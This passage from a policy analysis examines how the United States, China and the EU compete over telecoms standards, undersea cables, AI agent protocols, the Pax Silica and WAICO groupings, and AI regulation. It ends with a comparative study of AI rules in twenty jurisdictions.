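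Huawei took New IP to the ITU, the standards body where governments have the most power and engineers the least, and still failed. This suggests that those who raised the alarm were right about the intentions but overestimated the results. Even a successful vote would not have forced anyone to use the protocols. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that many companies already ignore the ITU's telecoms standards because they consider the process too political.

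Their argument is weaker where a government is the buyer. Chinese railway companies have offered package deals that require Chinese standards, leaving the customer dependent on Chinese suppliers for maintenance. Their search found only a handful of documented cases, and they warn that this could mean either that the practice is rare or that few cases become public.

They conclude that the United States could do more harm than China by banning Chinese participants or withdrawing public funding. The allied companies Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung would suffer too, because they rely on selling the same equipment everywhere.

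### Spectrum and 6G

3GPP has begun to study 6G in its Release 20, and companies hope to sell the first networks around 2030. China set up a national group to promote 6G research in 2019, and its companies file more 6G patents than any other country's. CSIS's *The Missing Link in the AI Stack* estimates that Huawei's research budget is about five times as large as those of two of its main non-Chinese competitors.

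China's most effective move so far may have been opening the upper part of the 6 GHz radio band to mobile networks in 2023. Goujon and colleagues report that Brazil, India and countries across the EU signalled in 2025 that they would do the same. The United States has given the whole band to Wi-Fi, and the only other major markets to do so are Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

Manufacturers have to design antennas and chips for particular frequencies, so if most of the world uses the upper 6 GHz band for mobile service, companies that supply China can spread their costs over far more customers. American operators would have to use other frequencies and would have less equipment to choose from.

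European governments did not necessarily follow China, though. European mobile operators had lobbied for the band for years, and Nokia and Ericsson can sell equipment for it as easily as Huawei. In this case, allied states disagreed with Washington on a technical question because their own industries' interests were closer to China's.

Goujon and colleagues expect China to develop industrial uses of wireless networks at home, show that they work, and then ask other countries to adopt its choices. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a directory of more than 560 factory and industrial uses of private 5G networks. China has about a billion 5G subscribers, compared with roughly 700 million in the G7+. Since 2018, Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7.

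Companies plan to run AI inside 6G networks, which could give the United States and its allies an opening in telecoms. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in Nokia, partly to develop radio networks that run on Nvidia's chips. If operators come to want these networks, a lead in AI chips could become a lead in telecoms equipment. An ally that replaced its Huawei equipment with such a network would then depend more on American technology.

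The United States has also promoted Open RAN, a set of standards meant to let operators combine radio equipment from different makers. This would be the most direct remedy for lock-in, but mixed systems are harder to assemble than a single supplier's and can perform worse. In July 2025, Congress took back $850 million of the $1.5 billion it had approved to support Open RAN.

### Undersea cables and the Digital Silk Road

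Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of data traffic between continents. The United States and its allies are well ahead in building them. Three of the four main builders are America's SubCom, Japan's NEC and France's Alcatel Submarine Networks, and the fourth is China's HMN Tech, formerly part of Huawei.

Estimates of HMN Tech's share of cable building depend on the method used. Chilukuri and Scanlon find that the company built nearly one in five new cables between 2020 and 2024. Goujon and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies accounted for just 10 percent of new installations by volume over the same years. Both can be right if HMN Tech builds shorter cables than its competitors. The company has built only 7 percent of the world's cable infrastructure, and according to one forecast, that share will fall to 5 percent.

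American pressure is a likely reason. Washington used sanctions and financial inducements to remove HMN Tech from SEA-ME-WE 6, a large cable project linking Southeast Asia and Europe. American technology companies also now own or lease almost half of all undersea bandwidth. Allied governments that worry about China tapping or cutting cables have reason to welcome this, but it gives American companies another central place in a network that allies use.

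The cables are part of the Digital Silk Road, which Beijing launched in 2015 to build digital infrastructure abroad. Chilukuri and Scanlon reviewed its first ten years through desk research and interviews in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Chinese officials now rarely use the name, and cheap lending by China's state policy banks has fallen by nearly 90 percent since 2016. Chilukuri and Scanlon argue that the initiative faded from view because it succeeded, as companies like Huawei now win contracts without the label. That is plausible for telecoms but hard to disprove, since the programme would count as a success whether or not it was visible.

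The evidence on AI is less favourable to China. American companies had more than 60 percent of the world cloud market in 2024, while Alibaba and Tencent together had 6 percent. A Malaysian plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI chips stalled after the government disowned it. China's strength abroad is still mainly in networks, cameras and other equipment that it could sell without leading in AI.

For allied states, the Digital Silk Road is mostly a threat to exports. When Huawei builds a network in Indonesia or Brazil, Nokia or Ericsson doesn't get that contract. Chilukuri and Scanlon say Chinese subsidies sometimes let Huawei and ZTE bid at least 30 percent less than Western companies. They also warn that Washington can't easily ask other countries to avoid dependence on Beijing while using tariffs and export controls against those countries.

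### Whether better AI brings more say

Neither country's position in AI models seems to have changed its power in these bodies much. Huawei's influence in 3GPP came from years of research, a protected home market and many engineers. It won its place in 5G in 2016, before modern language models existed. In SC 42, a country's vote counts the same however good its models are. Better models could help delegates draft more proposals, but standards bodies already receive more weak proposals than they want.

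The American lead has had a clearer effect outside the formal bodies, in standards for AI agents. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to connect to databases and other software. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it, as did Chinese companies such as Alibaba, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Developers used the protocol because popular models supported it, without any vote by national delegations. This is roughly what we would expect if the claim about AI and control is right.

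The US government wants to build on this. In February 2026, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, started an initiative on standards for agents, covering security, identity and how agents from different makers work together. The initiative also aims to strengthen American leadership in international standards bodies, which suggests officials don't expect a lead in AI models to bring that leadership automatically.

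But the protocol gives Washington little to withhold, because anyone can use it for free. A French ministry could use it to connect a Chinese model to its own files. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) names shared protocols as one of the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. An ally would lose more control if governments or large customers required agents to prove their identity through a service run by one company or country. That service could become a hub like SWIFT, and allied states have a better chance of preventing this while engineers are still writing the specification.

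## Pax Silica, China's rival body and Europe's AI rules

The United States and China have each founded a group in which the host government has more say over the agenda than any one government usually has in a standards body. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. The EU has instead tried to shape AI through a law that foreign developers must obey if they want European customers.

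### What Pax Silica's members signed

Seven countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the UK, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025, according to a Yonhap report in Lokmat Times. Canada, Taiwan and the EU attended as guests. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the full text, in which the signatories agree to cooperate in areas including minerals, energy, chips, networks and frontier models.

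The declaration creates no legal duties. Its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor", and it sets no deadlines, penalties or procedures for expelling a member. Two of its promises would still matter a great deal to allies if governments kept them.

Pax Silica's signatories promised to build and deploy only "trusted information networks", free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". Germany joined in June 2026, although most of its 5G antennas were Chinese at the start of that year, so membership evidently didn't require removing them first. The signatories also promised to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Six months after the signing ceremony, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for all foreigners, including citizens of every other signatory.

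Pax Silica grew quickly. The European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined around the second summit, in June 2026. Bean counts 24 member countries after the summit, plus the EU and Taiwan, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing. Bean still considers it better placed than other groups of its kind.

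At the summit, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* describes the statement as a declaration on regulatory policy. So Washington used a supply chain partnership to get countries to sign a statement on how governments should regulate AI.

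The newest document is the San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026. Its ten signatories are the United States, the UK, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They are fewer than half of Pax Silica's members, and none of them is in the EU.

The ten governments agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and planned five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption, supply chains and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text brings no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The shared definitions may later serve as a basis for export controls, which start from a list of things to control. The EU had joined Pax Silica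 on the informal understanding that it would not have to copy American chip controls, which might explain why no EU government signed the agreement.

In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration doesn't contain the rules a blockade would need. American chip controls do restrict China's supply, but they predate Pax Silica and don't depend on it.

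### Money and cargo data

In March 2026, the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) examined public records and could not establish how much of the money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The full $250 million is less than half a percent of the International Energy Agency's $60 billion estimate for more diverse mineral supply chains.

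The department has also proposed a "Silicon Highway", a system for checking cargo that would start in Panama. In August, it opened applications for up to $50 million in funding and closed them eight days later. The public listing showed estimated total funding of $0, and by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner.

The system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to rate the risk of each shipment, and speed up customs for companies that qualify. American officials distrust China's LOGINK because it gathers similar records. National customs authorities would still decide whether to let cargo through, but the proposal leaves much open about who could see the records of an exporter in Japan or Germany and how that exporter could correct a wrong rating. If the system spread to other ports, it would be a new hub in Farrell and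 Newman's sense, created partly with AI.

Some Pax Silica projects also need large amounts of land. A planned hub in the Philippines, an American treaty ally, would cover about 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports mass protests against it at the time of the San Francisco signing. A government takes on very little burden by joining the partnership, but can face serious opposition at home if it hosts a project.

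### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement and a headquarters in Shanghai. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 along with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on July 16, 2026, and Xi announced the organisation the next day.

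Five more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). No EU country has joined, nor have Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia or the UK.

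WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, and gives no voting rule. The rule will matter because China could lose a simple majority vote to the other members, but a consensus requirement would let it block any decision.

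WAICO's appeal to poorer countries is fairly clear. Any state can join, whereas Washington chooses its partners. China plans about 5,000 training places through regional groups such as the African Union. WAICO is also supposed to match countries with suppliers and support open-source AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among its main functions. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and argued that every nation needs a say in AI.

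Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to write AI rules would win little backing without its popular models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, just before WAICO's launch. This is some evidence that progress in AI brings influence over rules, although China gained that influence while its models were slightly behind the frontier.

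The models may be less useful to WAICO's members than they look. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100s. Many members have few advanced chips, and Huawei has put off selling its own chips worldwide. A ministry in Togo or Laos would probably have to use Kimi on someone else's cloud, giving up much of the independence that open weights are supposed to bring. Chinese agencies have also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models.

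European analysts differ over how seriously to take the organisation. One contributor to a discussion published by CEIAS considers it more aspirational than effective so far but calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe. Another, Veronika Blablová, doubts that it should be seen mainly as a norm-setting body, since governance and standards are only part of its work. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, notes that the organisation's statements hardly mention human rights and that India stayed out.

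WAICO might affect allied states most directly through votes. In bodies where each country has one vote, such as the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, 37 countries would be useful to China if they took part and voted together. Brazil, Iran and Vietnam are unlikely to vote together on every question because they agree on too little. They seem more likely to do so on a proposal that Chinese engineers had drafted and few other members had the staff to study.

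### A draft letter about choosing sides

In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement. American officials planned to tell these countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI groups. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, in one of several passages quoted in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). A country that also joined China's group would miss out on AI investment opportunities reserved for Pax Silica members.

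The draft is good evidence of what officials wanted. It doesn't establish that the department sent the letter or that any country lost anything.

Kazakhstan was the only member of both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its president had praised China's leadership at the WAICO launch and said the organisation could become a leading institution. Kazakhstan has minerals that Pax Silica exists to secure, so expelling it would work against the partnership's purpose. It didn't sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did Germany or the Netherlands, so this is weak evidence that it had left or lost its place.

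Close allies would have given up little by agreeing, because none of them had joined WAICO. But they would have lost some of the bargaining power that comes from being free to deal with either side.

The draft also describes a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration as "a commitment". The December 2025 text contains nothing about joining other organisations, so the letter would have added a condition that members had not agreed to. The partnership had only 26 members, so at least nine of the 35 countries were outside it and would have had to accept the condition to join.

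### Pooled strength or the leader's terms

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, presents it as a defence against China. In July, he told the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese mineral controls had put allies "on alert" and hurt Japan and European countries (Seth, 2026, *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths*). He has also rejected "weaponised dependency" (Central Chronicle, *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*).

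This aim is sensible because an Australian mine, a Japanese magnet maker and a Gulf investment fund can build together what none could build alone, and even a modest alternative supply would weaken China's threats. But the members would have to commit money and purchases, and help any member that China punished. In Rhodium's "Winning" future, for example, the partners agree on a tariff that applies automatically if China cuts off critical supplies. Pax Silica has no similar mechanism. Japan was already a member when China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military in January 2026, but the declaration did not require the other members to respond.

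Helberg also described a different aim in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, where he said the United States must ensure that "American-led systems are the global default". A partnership with that goal serves American exporters. It mostly shifts an ally's dependence from one supplier to another rather than reducing it.

Washington's behaviour in November 2026 supports the less generous reading. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15 and came under the new American licensing rule for advanced chips four days later. The rule exempts qualifying American companies but not those from Japan, South Korea and the UK, which had also just signed the declaration. Exempting companies from these countries would have been an obvious step if the partnership were pooling strength among trusted partners.

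Members still have some freedom. Washington can call the meetings and draft the documents, but it can't make anyone sign them. More than half of the members didn't sign the San Francisco text, and the EU joined without promising to copy American chip controls.

On the whole, the club view fits the record better, though the club is weak. Washington can set terms because it controls chips and models that members want, and it could license or withhold them even if Pax Silica didn't exist. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply things that American AI companies can't easily replace. These countries might get more from Washington by asking together for specific concessions, such as equal treatment for their cloud companies, than by signing general declarations one at a time.

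### The EU AI Act

The EU has no frontier AI laboratory, but it has about 450 million fairly rich consumers. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, is a test of whether an ally can use such a market to set rules for technology that others lead in developing.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what 10,000 H100 chips can do in a month at 40 percent of their top speed. A California company that offers such a model in the EU has to test it for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The office can investigate and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

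These duties are short and general, and the details are in a 2025 code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. Meta refused to sign. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) notes that following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption that it complies with the duties. Only official European standards can do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also given up the Commission's power to make such a code binding on everyone.

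Whether European rules change products elsewhere depends on what the rules require. After the EU's data protection law of 2016, many companies rebuilt their systems to meet European requirements and used them worldwide, because running two systems cost more than running one. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the risk reports only for Europe, at little cost. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code will follow them for all its customers.

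Both can be right, because a customer in Brazil benefits if European rules lead a developer to train a dangerous ability out of its model, but not if they only lead it to file a document in Brussels. Much of the act's effect on frontier models will therefore depend on how far the AI Office pushes developers beyond paperwork.

Writing rules doesn't give the EU access to AI models either. The AI Office could fine Anthropic for failing to test Claude Fable 5, but it had no power to keep the model running in June 2026.

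### Why the EU postponed some of its rules

The act's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Its stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, were due in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone those rules until December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed in 2026.

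The United States put heavy pressure on Europe during these months. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. In a trade statement the same month, the EU had agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. In November, a few days after the Commission's proposal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules.

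European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including ASML, Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first. In September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and author of the EU's main report on competitiveness, also called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other guidance. A practical reason was that the standards were late. The Commission had asked European standards bodies in 2023 for specifications that companies could follow to show that a high-risk system complied, and the work was due in 2025. Without the standards, a hospital or a bank would have had to guess what the regulator would accept.

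The changes themselves are better evidence of why the EU made them than who complained about the rules. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which apply to many European companies, but kept in force the duties on developers of the most powerful models, which apply mainly to American companies. The Omnibus also slightly strengthens the AI Office by having some developers report serious incidents directly to it instead of through national authorities. If Washington had dictated the changes, they would probably have helped American laboratories more.

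American pressure probably contributed, since a government that fears tariffs on its cars will listen more readily to its own companies' complaints about regulation. Giving up the power to make the code binding on everyone also suits companies like Meta. But late standards and European lobbying would probably have caused a delay on their own.

Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, draws the harsher conclusion that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that countries without such developers can achieve more by governing how people use AI than how companies build it. The EU's experience so far doesn't quite fit his advice, because the EU kept its rules for model developers on schedule and postponed its rules for uses. But keeping a rule in force is easier than fining an American company under it.

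### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined what governments without frontier developers had enacted. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched the official texts of 19 countries and territories, plus the EU. The sample includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and Taiwan, as well as Brazil, Kenya and India.

They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and coded each provision in four areas. If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each place. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

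| Area | What the study found | What binds |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risk | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions | Economy-wide duties on developers only in the EU and South Korea |
| Testing and checking models | 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions | 6 provisions, of which 2 apply to model developers |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 183 provisions, of which 127 prohibit something | About half of the 90 bans on uses and a fifth of the 24 bans on capabilities |
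| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | Duties on AI developers only in the EU |

Governments have thus settled on similar subjects but seldom on binding duties. In 90 of the 136 provisions on testing, the organisation responsible can check itself. Most provisions that require a test don't specify what counts as a pass, and 56 percent of the prohibitions don't indicate who would notice a breach.

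The study's abstract slightly overstates the EU's lead. According to the abstract, no developer outside the EU has a binding duty to evaluate models, but the detailed findings include such a duty in South Korea's AI law. South Korea is an important case because it chose to write binding rules for developers without having a frontier laboratory and while relying on American troops. Its law has gaps, such as the lack of a channel for reporting serious incidents, though the government was consulting on a rule that might partly fill that gap.

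The EU also looks strong partly because of the study's design. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their categories from the AI Act and from OECD and G7 documents, so the act was likely to fit them best. Their counts measure how much governments have written, which can differ from how much companies comply. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also requires tests from companies that want to sell generative AI to the government, which gives it some power over foreign developers without a general law.

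Few countries have copied the AI Act's rules for powerful models, and no other jurisdiction in the sample has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. Several have borrowed its approach to high-risk uses. A Chilean bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and an expert described the government's latest version as closely modelled on the EU law. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

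Joining WAICO, China's organisation, evidently hasn't stopped Brazil and Kenya from considering European ideas. Each has a bill that would place mandatory duties on AI developers, much as the EU does. Neither bill has passed, so it's too early to know whether membership will affect the final rules.

Governments have been quicker to set up institutions that test AI models than to require companies to submit models for testing. Of the eleven jurisdictions with such an institution, only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many of the best American models, but it has no statutory mandate and depends on companies to offer them.
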